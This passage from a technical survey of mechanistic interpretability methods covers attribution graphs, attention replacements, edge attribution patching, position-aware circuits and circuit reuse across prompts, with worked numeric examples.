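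Other gaps come from the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that transcoders only approximate MLP blocks, so a circuit built from them may cover only part of the mechanism. In an extreme case from *Circuit Tracing*, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. To find out why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a reader has to notice that the suppressed features are missing, for instance by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

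### Replacing the attention layers

A more ambitious approach is to train a more interpretable replacement for an attention layer, as transcoders do for MLP blocks. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a layer of the original model. Some of the new heads were interpretable, including several that performed induction, but the results were messy and they could not resolve the difficulties in training.

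The researchers had more success with multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves from source tokens to destination tokens through its own attention pattern, a fixed combination of the original heads' patterns. When they limited each feature to a single head, the transcoder generally needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that several heads often share a behaviour, so even a correct list of head loadings may split one operation among many heads. The evidence is indirect, though, and Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of this in a real language model. Multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

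Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns its own QK matrices as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined it with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. Many of Lorsa's parameters went unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to a mismatch between random starting values and a head's outputs, which occupy relatively few dimensions. Initializing Lorsa within those dimensions and with the original query and key weights left far fewer parameters unused and made it imitate the original attention more accurately.

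Since April 2026, researchers have been able to trace such graphs in a larger language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the public tool for this in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. A team at Fudan University had replaced both the model's MLP blocks and its attention layers, so attention features now have nodes of their own. For each of these features, the tool lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

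Luger and colleagues point out that in both Lorsa and multi-token transcoders, each attention feature can write in only one direction, whereas an induction head has to copy many different tokens. These methods therefore split induction into many features, although it may be better understood as a single behaviour. The QK side also remains complicated, because each score still depends on many directions at once.

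Another option, used in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), is to train the model itself to use fewer links. Accounting for 90% of the attention behind an edge in an attribution graph took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. On a prompt about the opposite of "large", the sparse model's graph had four clear groups: features for opposites, features for largeness, features for text in brackets, and the answer "small". However, this simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original may reach the same answer by other routes.

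## Token positions in circuits averaged over many prompts

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Researchers who want to know how a model performs a whole task usually look for a task circuit, and they automate most of the search. A program scores every edge on several hundred prompts, adds up each edge's scores over the token positions, averages the totals over the prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. The resulting subgraph of the component graph shows which heads matter but not at which tokens. Adding up the scores over positions can also rank the wrong edges highest.

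### Scoring every edge at once

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm tests edges one at a time by activation patching and removes those that hardly affect the output. Each test takes a forward pass, and the component graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass.

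The forward passes run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The backward pass computes gradients, which show how much a chosen measure M would change if each number inside the model changed slightly. M is often the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

g(u → v) = (z*_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v M

Here z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, z*_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v M is the gradient of M with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. For example, if z*_u − z_u is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −2, so patching the edge should lower M by about 2.

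An edge in the component graph covers every token position, so u has one output vector for each token, and the score is a sum over positions t:

g(u → v) = Σ_t (z*_(u,t) − z_(u,t))ᵀ ∇_(v,t) M

Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of this score for each pair of prompts, average over the pairs and keep the top k edges. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) also sums scores over positions before averaging over prompts, in a language model without attention heads.

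On a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Even so, averaged over three tasks, the method was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. A rough ranking may be enough to separate most of the important edges from the unimportant ones, although the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard. Syed and colleagues recommend using the fast method first and then running ACDC on the edges that remain.

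The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much here as in ordinary patching. *Beyond Patching* (2026) states that the two prompts must differ only in the feature under study and match in length and in how the tokenizer splits them. Otherwise, the difference z*_u − z_u also reflects incidental changes in wording.

### Cancellation and overestimation

Suppose three edges have these scores on a prompt of six tokens:

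| Edge | Scores at positions 1 to 6 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, +100, 0, −95, 0, 0 | 5 | 195 | 100 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, +30, 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | +6, +6, +6, +6, +6, +6 | 36 | 36 | 6 |

Edge A has the two largest effects in the table, but they nearly cancel, so A ranks last when we sum each edge's effects. If we took absolute values before summing, A would rank first, but B, which matters at one position, would still rank below C, which has a small effect at every position. B ranks above C only in the last column.

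The sum of 5 for A estimates how M would change if we patched A at all six positions at once. But a circuit might need A at position 4, where patching it lowers M, and perform better without it at position 2, where patching it raises M. The component graph can't include an edge at only one position.

Haklay and colleagues measured how much cancellation and overestimation change the ranking of edges in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They measured cancellation by comparing a ranking based on sums of absolute scores with one in which positive and negative scores could cancel across positions. They measured overestimation by comparing the ranking based on sums of absolute scores with one based on each edge's largest absolute score in a prompt. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the prompts.

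| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Each percentage is the share of edges in one ranking's top group that are missing from the other's. Cancellation changes about one in six of the top 1% of edges, over four times as many as a change of prompts does. The rankings disagree most about the highest-scoring edges, which are the ones that end up in small circuits. These figures measure only how much the rankings differ. Determining which ranking yields the better circuit requires building circuits and testing their faithfulness.

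### Scoring edges between positions

Haklay and colleagues' alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, uses the position graph, so a circuit can include an edge at one position and omit it at others. The original formula still scores edges between components at the same position. It does not cover edges along which a head moves information from a source token to a destination token, so the researchers score these separately.

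Each link consists of three edges, one each for the source's value, the source's key and the destination's query. To score one of them, the researchers take a single vector from the corrupted run and work out what the head would then write at the destination:

- For the value edge, they replace the value at source s and leave the attention pattern as it was.
- For the key edge, they replace the key at s, which changes the score z_ds, and recompute the softmax over all the source tokens.
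- For the query edge, they use the corrupted query only in the score z_ds, leave the scores of the other source tokens unchanged, and recompute the softmax.

The edge's score is (h*_d − h_d)ᵀ ∇M, where h_d is the head's original output at the destination, h*_d is the recomputed output, and the gradient is taken at the head's output.

In "The cat brought toys it", the head that links "it" to animals gives "cat" a score of 3 and the other three tokens scores of 0, so "cat" has a weight of 0.87. If copying "cat" at full attention adds 2 to M and copying the other tokens adds nothing, the head contributes 0.87 × 2 = 1.74. The corrupted prompt has "van" instead of "cat", with a key that scores 0 and a value that adds nothing to M. Replacing only the value removes the whole contribution, so the value edge scores −1.74. Replacing only the key lowers the weight to 0.25 and the contribution to 0.5,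 so the key edge scores −1.24. The value edge's score measures how much the answer depends on what the head copies from "cat". The key edge's score, which graphs made with frozen attention leave out, measures how much the answer depends on "cat" attracting the head's attention.

The position graph averages about 593,000 edges for IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million in Llama 3 8B. The researchers build the circuit backwards from the logits at the final position, because keeping only the highest-scoring edges could leave some that connect to nothing. At each step, they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. When the circuit reaches the size they want, they remove any node that has no path from the token embeddings.

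### Why gradients miss saturated attention

Haklay and colleagues recompute the softmax because a gradient can badly underestimate the effect of a key or query. When a head places nearly all its attention on one token, small changes in the scores barely affect it, but a large enough change still moves the attention to other tokens.

In the cat example, the plain gradient estimates the key edge's effect as −0.68, about half of the true −1.24. If "cat" had an attention score of 8, its weight would be 0.999. Replacing its key would still reduce the weight to 0.25 and lower M by 1.50, but the gradient would predict a drop of only 0.016. An edge that determines where the head attends would therefore look about 90 times less important than it is.

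In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had already identified this problem in attribution patching for single components. In Pythia 12B, they compared a ranking of nodes by estimated effect with a ranking from real patching. Many of the important nodes that the estimates missed were keys and queries whose replacement changed the attention weights considerably. Recomputing the softmax for every key and query takes less compute than two forward passes, and this change accounted for most of the improvement in their example.

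Kramár and colleagues also found a kind of cancellation unrelated to token positions. A component can affect the output directly, and indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. Overestimating the indirect effect by a tenth, as −9.9, reduces the estimated total to +0.1. They therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Their scores distinguish token positions, but Haklay and colleagues point out that Kramár and colleagues tested the scores only on prompts built from templates and did not use them to find circuits.

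Other researchers change the gradient. Edin and colleagues recompute the softmax at a higher temperature in the backward pass, which divides the scores by 2 and makes the attention weights more even. With a score of 8, the weight of "cat" would fall from 0.999 to 0.95, where the softmax is much steeper. Their main aim is to correct for attention self-repair. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values. *EAP-GP* (2025) proposes another method for saturation. With 99.2% of edges removed, circuits for a task about countries and their capitals scored 44% with plain edge attribution patching, 75% with integrated gradients and 83% with the new method. On IOI, the three scores were much closer, at 56%, 60% and 61%, so better gradients help far more on some tasks than on others.

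In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. They approximate this error with the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component's output and H contains the second derivatives of M. For one component, this takes one extra backward pass. Comparing the size of this term with the original estimate also shows which estimates are unreliable, so researchers need to correct only those. In Llama 3.1 8B, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

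By this argument, recomputing the softmax inside one head only partly solves the problem, because the rest of the calculation still relies on a gradient. But Zhang and Wang's direct comparison of local and later effects used the activation functions of MLP neurons, so it does not show how much of the error in keys and queries remains after the softmax is recomputed. Position-aware patching recomputes the softmax for edges between positions, but it uses the original formula for an edge from an earlier component into a key or query at the same position. The method can therefore still miss the component that made a token attract attention, because of saturation.

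### The Greater-Than task

Haklay and colleagues first tested their method on the Greater-Than task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". A correct continuation is a two-digit number above 41. In the corrupted prompt, the war starts in 1701, so almost any two digits would be correct, even low ones. M is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones.

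This task suits the method because every prompt has the same number of tokens and each position always has the same role, so the researchers could average the scores separately for each position. They used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them, and included only prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly. Circuits with positions were about as faithful as circuits without them but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows from the definition, since a circuit without positions has to include each chosen edge at every token, but the result also shows that the model doesn't need most of those copies.

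Even this simple template depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. After a prompt that ends in "17", it tends to produce white space and gets none of the answers right, so the researchers could not use the task with that model.

### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Most tasks have prompts of different lengths. If one prompt begins "The war lasted" and another "The Black Plague lasted", position 3 is the verb in the first and part of the event's name in the second. Averaging the scores at position 3 would mix the two. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their work on IOI by defining five roles by hand, such as the indirect object and the second mention of the subject, and comparing tokens by role.

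A schema extends this idea to the whole prompt. It divides every prompt into the same sequence of spans, each made up of consecutive tokens with a common role. The schema that Haklay and colleagues wrote for the Mary and John sentence divides its fourteen tokens into nine spans:

| Span | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prefix | When |
| Indirect object | Mary |
| Conjunction | and |
| Subject, first mention | John |
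| Token after the subject | went |
| First action | to the store, |
| Subject, second mention | John |
| Second action | gave a drink |
| Final word | to |

The researchers score the edges of each prompt in its own position graph. They then add up all the scores of a given type of edge between two spans and average over the prompts:

g_S(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′)

Here e is an edge between spans, x runs over the prompts in D, and e′ runs over the edges of prompt x that correspond to e. The researchers use these averages to build a circuit in which each node is a component at a span. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, they replace each edge between spans with all the corresponding edges between tokens.

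Writing schemas by hand takes time and requires knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them and apply them to the prompts. In one version, the researchers marked the tokens that most affected the model's output, according to its gradients, and told Claude to give a token its own span if it was marked in many examples. On Greater-Than, the markings led Claude to separate the first two digits of the start year from the last two, as the researchers had done by hand, instead of putting all four in one span. Small circuits became more faithful as a result. This split makes sense because the valid answers depend on the last two digits.

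Circuits with schemas did better than those without positions on Greater-Than and IOI in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and a gender-bias task in Llama 3 8B. At much smaller sizes, they more often predicted the same token as the full model. Schemas that Claude wrote with the marked tokens were about as good as those written by people, but the process was not always reliable. Without the markings, Claude could validly apply its own schema to between 48% and 92% of one set of IOI prompts over three runs. The main results come from the best run of each type.

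The gender-bias task, Winobias, tests how a model interprets pronouns. In one prompt, a doctor offers a nurse some apples "because she had too many of them", and the model has to complete a statement about who "she" is. Llama 3 8B gave the stereotyped answer, "nurse", on 65% of such prompts and the correct answer, "doctor", on 35%. The researchers kept only the prompts with stereotyped answers and looked for the circuit behind them. Small circuits often gave the correct answer, but the bias returned as more edges were added. The researchers suggest that some components support both answers at once, so the first edges added can favour an answer that the full model does not give.

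### One function for each role

A schema requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. IOI prompts break this rule when the subject comes before the indirect object, as in "When John and Mary went to the store". Haklay and colleagues therefore had to find a separate circuit for each word order. Putting both names in one span would have mixed the edges from "Mary" with those from "John", which must stay distinct in the circuit.

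Adding up scores within a span can also bring cancellation back. If an edge scores +40 at "store" and −38 at the comma after it, its score for the span "to the store," is only 2. Shorter spans reduce this problem but make it harder to fit the same schema to every prompt.

By averaging over prompts, the researchers also assume that a role has the same function in all of them. A label such as "indirect object" describes the token's place in the sentence, and the model may process such tokens differently from one prompt to another. Suppose it uses edge A on half the prompts and edge B on the other half, and each scores 40 when used. Both edges average 20, so the circuit may include both even though no prompt uses both. If an edge scores +40 on half the prompts and −40 on the other half, its average is 0 and the circuit may omit it. Syed and colleagues prevent the second error by taking absolute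 values before averaging, but the formula for schemas averages signed scores.

Urrutia and colleagues' test with people and their favourite colours gives reason to doubt the assumption. The person in the question had the same role in every prompt, but the balance between content matching and positional attention depended on that person's place in the list. A schema with one span for the person would have averaged over this variation.

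Opposite signs also arose in a later application of the method. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters rate texts. They paired prompts of equal length, such as one with two similar sentences and one with two dissimilar sentences. The clean prompt deserved the higher rating in half the pairs, and the corrupted prompt did in the rest. The same edge could raise the rating in one pair and lower it in another, so they adjusted the edge scores for which prompt deserved the higher rating before combining them.

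In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges in the corrupted run recovered nearly all of the difference in rating, while restoring random edges recovered almost none. For Gemma 3 12B, recovery stayed near zero on two tasks. The successes extend position-aware patching to models far larger than GPT-2 small. However, when Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuits for different tasks, they ignored token positions and counted only shared components and edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise define their 75 circuits by edges between components and do not test for differences between token positions. Two circuits that match by these measures could still move information between different tokens.

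## How much a circuit changes between prompts of one task

Averaging a circuit over a task's prompts hides more detail when the circuits for the individual prompts differ more. Researchers can measure these differences by extracting a separate circuit for each prompt and comparing them.

### Heads and MLP blocks mostly recur

Li and Subramani made this comparison for six tasks: IOI, adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", choosing an object's colour from labelled options, answering easier multiple-choice science questions, and answering harder ones. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

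For each task, the researchers scored the parts of a model on 1,000 prompts using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The 10% of parts with the highest scores on a prompt formed its circuit. The parts were attention heads and MLP blocks in one version of the experiment, and individual MLP neurons in another. The researchers summed each part's scores over the token positions and compared only nodes, so a head counts as the same part even if it links different tokens on every prompt.

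The parts that appear in at least a share P of the prompt circuits form the task circuit, S_P. If C_i is the circuit for prompt i and there are n prompts, the reuse measure is

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σ_i |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over the prompts. Suppose four prompts have circuits of five parts each. Three parts appear in all four circuits, a fourth part appears in two, and every other part appears in only one. At P = 50%, the task circuit has the four parts that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. These make up 4/5 of two prompt circuits and 3/5 of the other two, so reuse is 70%. At P = 100%, the task circuit has only the three parts that appear in every prompt circuit, so reuse is 60%.

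At P = 50%, the median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons. Stricter thresholds lowered both figures. Mean reuse of heads and MLP blocks was 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% when a part had to appear in every circuit. A part fails this strictest threshold if it misses the top 10% on just one prompt in 1,000, which could be due to an error in the scores or a real difference between prompts.

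The same MLP block can therefore appear in nearly every prompt's circuit even though the highest-scoring neurons inside it change. Some of this change may be noise. Each prompt's circuit contains more than 20,000 neurons, many of which probably score close to the cut-off, so a small difference between prompts could move them in or out. On most tasks, ablating the few neurons that did recur lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of random neurons.

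IOI was an exception, and a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with sparse-autoencoder features in place of neurons and found 256 features that appeared in at least half of the IOI prompts' circuits. Removing these features left the model's accuracy at 100%. When they removed the features in each prompt's own circuit, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. However, the second test removed at least four times as many features, which may partly explain its larger effect.

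### The recurring parts also serve other tasks

High reuse is more informative about how a model does a task if the recurring parts are specific to that task. To test whether they are, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. Ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more when the circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, but by 29.4 points more when they consisted of neurons.

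The circuits of different tasks shared many heads and MLP blocks. Their Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two together, averaged 0.56 across pairs of tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt's circuit contains 70 of the model's 700 heads and MLP blocks. Two circuits of that size with an index of 0.56 share about 50 parts, whereas two random ones would share about seven.

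MLP blocks account for much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them among its 234 parts, and they made up 93.5% of its task circuits on average. In a Gemma model, the researchers found identical circuits for IOI and for the logical expressions. MLP blocks process each position separately, so a circuit made almost entirely of them reveals little about how information moves between tokens. It is also hard to construct a fair control for such a circuit. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, which leaves too few for a random set of the same size and composition. Attention heads made up a larger share in Llama 3.2 3B, between 51% and 74% of each task circuit.

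In that model, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. The three heads differ in where they attend from the final token. One mostly acts as an attention sink, with 76% of its attention on the token that marks the start of the text. Another places 47% of its attention on the names in IOI prompts, 34% on the digits in addition problems, and 47% on the words "true" and "false" in logical expressions. The third divides its attention between the start token and the rest of the prompt, including the labels of the answer options in multiple-choice questions. At least two of these shared heads therefore form different edges from task to task.

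When the researchers ablated only the parts of the addition circuit that were unique to addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the unique parts reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

Given these results, it is risky to infer that two tasks use the same algorithm because their circuits share parts. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The model may well use a similar procedure for both tasks, but the overlap alone cannot establish this if the circuits for addition and science questions also overlap heavily.

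A model can reuse the same parts across prompts of a task without being good at the task. In OLMo 2 1B, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training and later declined. During that early period, parts found in at least 95% of the circuits made up between 44% and 67% of a prompt's circuit. The model's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks stayed near chance for most of training, so the early reuse on those tasks cannot have come from a working solution.

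The search method affected the circuits even more than the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with relevance patching, which is similar to EAP-IG but has a modified backward pass. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. This may be because relevance patching treats attention patterns as constants in the backward pass, so a component's score leaves out its effect on where later heads attend.

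The methods did agree that heads and MLP blocks are reused much more than neurons. Under relevance patching, median reuse was 78.4% for heads and MLP blocks and 4.5% for neurons. But the head and MLP circuits found by relevance patching were only slightly more important than random ones. Ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set did, by an average of 11% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 56% for the EAP-IG circuits. All of these tasks need only a short answer, and the models are small, so reuse may differ in larger models or longer outputs.

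### Instructions and worked examples

Prompts for the same task can differ much more than two IOI sentences do. A user can ask for a capital with an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", or with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for attention heads that respond to both kinds of prompt. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 17 simple tasks, such as naming capitals, producers and antonyms.

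The researchers converted each head's output directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. On prompts about capitals, some heads gave high scores to words such as "cities" and "towns", which describe the task rather than the answer. The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head qualified on a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens was on a list of words for the task. It qualified for a prompt style if this happened on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

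On average, the two styles shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. The 10% criterion is lenient, because a head can count as shared even if most prompts in both styles do not activate it in this way.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether the shared heads also write similar information. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one style and patched the averages into prompts such as "Japan:", which do not mention the task. When scaled up, outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from prompts about a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. The intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so on some tasks other parts of the model must account for most of the performance.

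Lexical task heads serve more than one task. The same head promotes words for cities on prompts about capitals and words for companies on prompts about who makes a product. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that tasks share many parts, but tasks that share a head can still differ in what it writes, which a list of heads would not show.

A head's output can keep the same content but vary in strength between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer. When Yang and colleagues replaced these outputs on failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. Later heads, which retrieve the answer itself, also gave the answer higher scores after the replacement. In the effective graph, some failures occur because edges carry too weak a signal, even though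 the same heads are available.

A misleading example can also strengthen a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, so the example fits two tasks. Prompts with such examples tended to activate fewer heads for the intended task and to activate the heads for the competing task more strongly.

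The overlap between prompt styles also depends on which type of head researchers look for. Earlier studies extracted function vectors, another kind of internal task representation that makes the model carry out the task. Yang and colleagues note that the heads that produce these vectors are mostly different for instructions and examples. A model can therefore process two prompts for one task partly through shared heads and partly through separate ones, so the overlap for one type of head does not describe the whole circuit.

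### Tracing what makes a head attend

A head that appears in two prompts' circuits may attend to the answer for a different reason in each. The ACC++ method of Franco and colleagues looks for these reasons. Its name comes from attention-causal communication, the idea that earlier components tell a head where to attend by writing into the few directions that its QK matrix reads. It works in four steps:

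1. Choose a head, a destination token d and a source token s to which the head attends.
2. Write the residual-stream vector at the destination as the sum of what earlier components have added, x_d = Σ_c o_c. The components c are the token embedding and all the heads and MLP blocks in earlier layers.
3. Split the QK matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition, which gives Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. The head compares direction u_k at the destination with direction v_k at the source, and σ_k sets how much the comparison counts. Then project each component's output onto each u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
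4. Rank the candidates by how much they contribute to the attention weight A_ds, and remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The signals removed become edges of the circuit.

The candidate for component c and direction k adds (o_cᵀu_k) σ_k (v_kᵀx_j) to the score of source token j. These contributions add up exactly to the head's attention scores. The researchers repeat the procedure for the source side, projecting what components wrote at the source tokens onto the directions v_k. There, they remove a signal from every source token at once, because each token's share of attention depends on the scores of all of them.

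This competition also affects the ranking. A signal that raises every token's score equally has no effect on attention, however large it is. Let C_ij be what candidate i adds to the score of token j, and let p(t) be the attention weights after multiplying all the scores by t. The candidate's importance is

IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) (C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)) dt

The expression in brackets is the difference between what the candidate adds to the chosen token's score and the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all the tokens' scores. If the candidate adds 4 to every score, the difference is zero and so is the candidate's importance.

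For example, suppose a head can attend to ten tokens. "Mary" has a score of 5, to which three signals contribute 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the other nine tokens have scores of 0. This gives "Mary" a weight of 0.94. Removing the largest signal lowers its score to 2 and its weight to 0.45. Also removing the second largest lowers its score to 0.5 and its weight to 0.15. If the threshold is 0.25, the search stops there, so the circuit includes the first two signals but not the third.

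Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5/d for IOI, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Uniform attention would give each token a weight of 1/d, so the method stops when the chosen token gets less than two and a half times the uniform weight. They selected this value from the distribution of attention weights. Lower thresholds produce larger circuits, so a circuit's size depends partly on this choice.

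To trace a whole prompt, the researchers start with the components that directly affect the logit of the correct answer. They find the signals that made each of these heads attend where it did, then move to the heads that wrote those signals, and repeat until no signals are left to trace. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. An earlier version of the method gave 205 nodes and 639 edges.

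ACC++ needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt, so unlike circuits from activation patching, its circuits do not depend on the choice of a second prompt. It also works with rotary position encoding. It applies the rotations to the token vectors before the QK matrix, so each head needs only one set of directions for all distances between tokens.

The edges in ACC++ show why heads attended to their source tokens, but not where the copied content came from. When a signal comes from an MLP block, ACC++ does not determine what made the block write it. Kamath and colleagues' attribution method also splits attention scores, but it uses learned features, whereas ACC++ uses directions taken from the model's own weights. These directions may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

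The researchers therefore used language models to describe the signals. One model was given texts in which a signal was strong and wrote a short description of it. A second model judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. The descriptions passed a statistical test of this for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. A description that passes fits better than chance, but it may still be too broad or miss part of what the signal conveys. In a separate experiment, ablating signals changed performance on IOI much more than ablating random ones did, which is evidence that the signals matter.

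### Name order in GPT-2 and wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace circuits for IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In an ABBA prompt the indirect object comes first, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A BABA prompt begins with "John and Mary" instead. They started with 100 prompts for each combination of wording and order, 3,000 in total, and kept those the model answered correctly.

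They treated each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the singular direction that carries its signal, and measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard index. They then repeatedly merged the closest groups of circuits. The labels do not include token positions, so an ABBA circuit and a BABA circuit would count as identical if they differed only in whether a link to "Mary" started at position 2 or position 4.

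In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and wording made no clear difference within either. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma 2 2B, the ABBA and BABA circuits tended to separate, but several clusters mixed both name orders and different wordings. Even on the same task, a prompt change that reorganises one model's circuit may therefore barely affect another's.

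The researchers compared the most typical GPT-2 small circuit from each cluster. Both circuits include head (9,9) (layer 9, head 9, counting from 0), one of the name movers in the original IOI circuit. The researchers summed the signals this head receives at the destination token, and the totals for ABBA and BABA had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they point in partly opposite directions. The totals on the source side had a similarity near zero. The head copies the indirect object in both cases, but different information makes it attend there.

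The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Head (8,6) attends from "to" to "Jack" and writes the same feature at "to". Head (9,9) matches the two and attends to "Kelly". The description is supported by the texts that activate this signal most strongly, many of which contain numbered or lettered pairs, such as the "2" in "IRS-1 and IRS-2" or a "y" that follows an "x".

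This method cannot work for the typical ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the answer, "Justin", is the first item in the pair. Here head (9,9) receives signals with vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element. In both circuits, though, several MLP blocks mark the correct name as a proper noun, and a matching signal at "to" helps direct attention to it.

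These two prompts also differ in their names and wording, so some differences between them may not be due to the order of the names. Order is the more likely explanation for the main contrast, because GPT-2's circuits did not cluster by wording, but comparing prompts that differ only in order would be a more direct test. The descriptions are only suggestive, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, because a language model wrote them. The cosine similarity at head (9,9) does not depend on the descriptions.

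In Pythia-160M, the circuits for two wordings differed in a more limited way. One typical prompt has people "working at the store", while the other has them "commuting to the station", which adds an extra "to" before the final one. In the second prompt, head (4,5) also acts at the final "to" and marks it as a word that comes before a noun phrase, which apparently helps the model recognise that this "to" introduces the indirect object. Most other heads receive similar signals in both circuits, although the tokens involved change. A small difference in wording can thus add a step that concerns the sentence's grammar rather than the names.

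For GPT-2 small, these findings support Haklay and colleagues' decision to look for separate IOI circuits for the two name orders. A circuit averaged over both orders would still contain head (9,9) but would mix the signals from two ways of finding the name. For Pythia-160M, most of the variation would remain after separating prompts by name order.

### The same task in four languages

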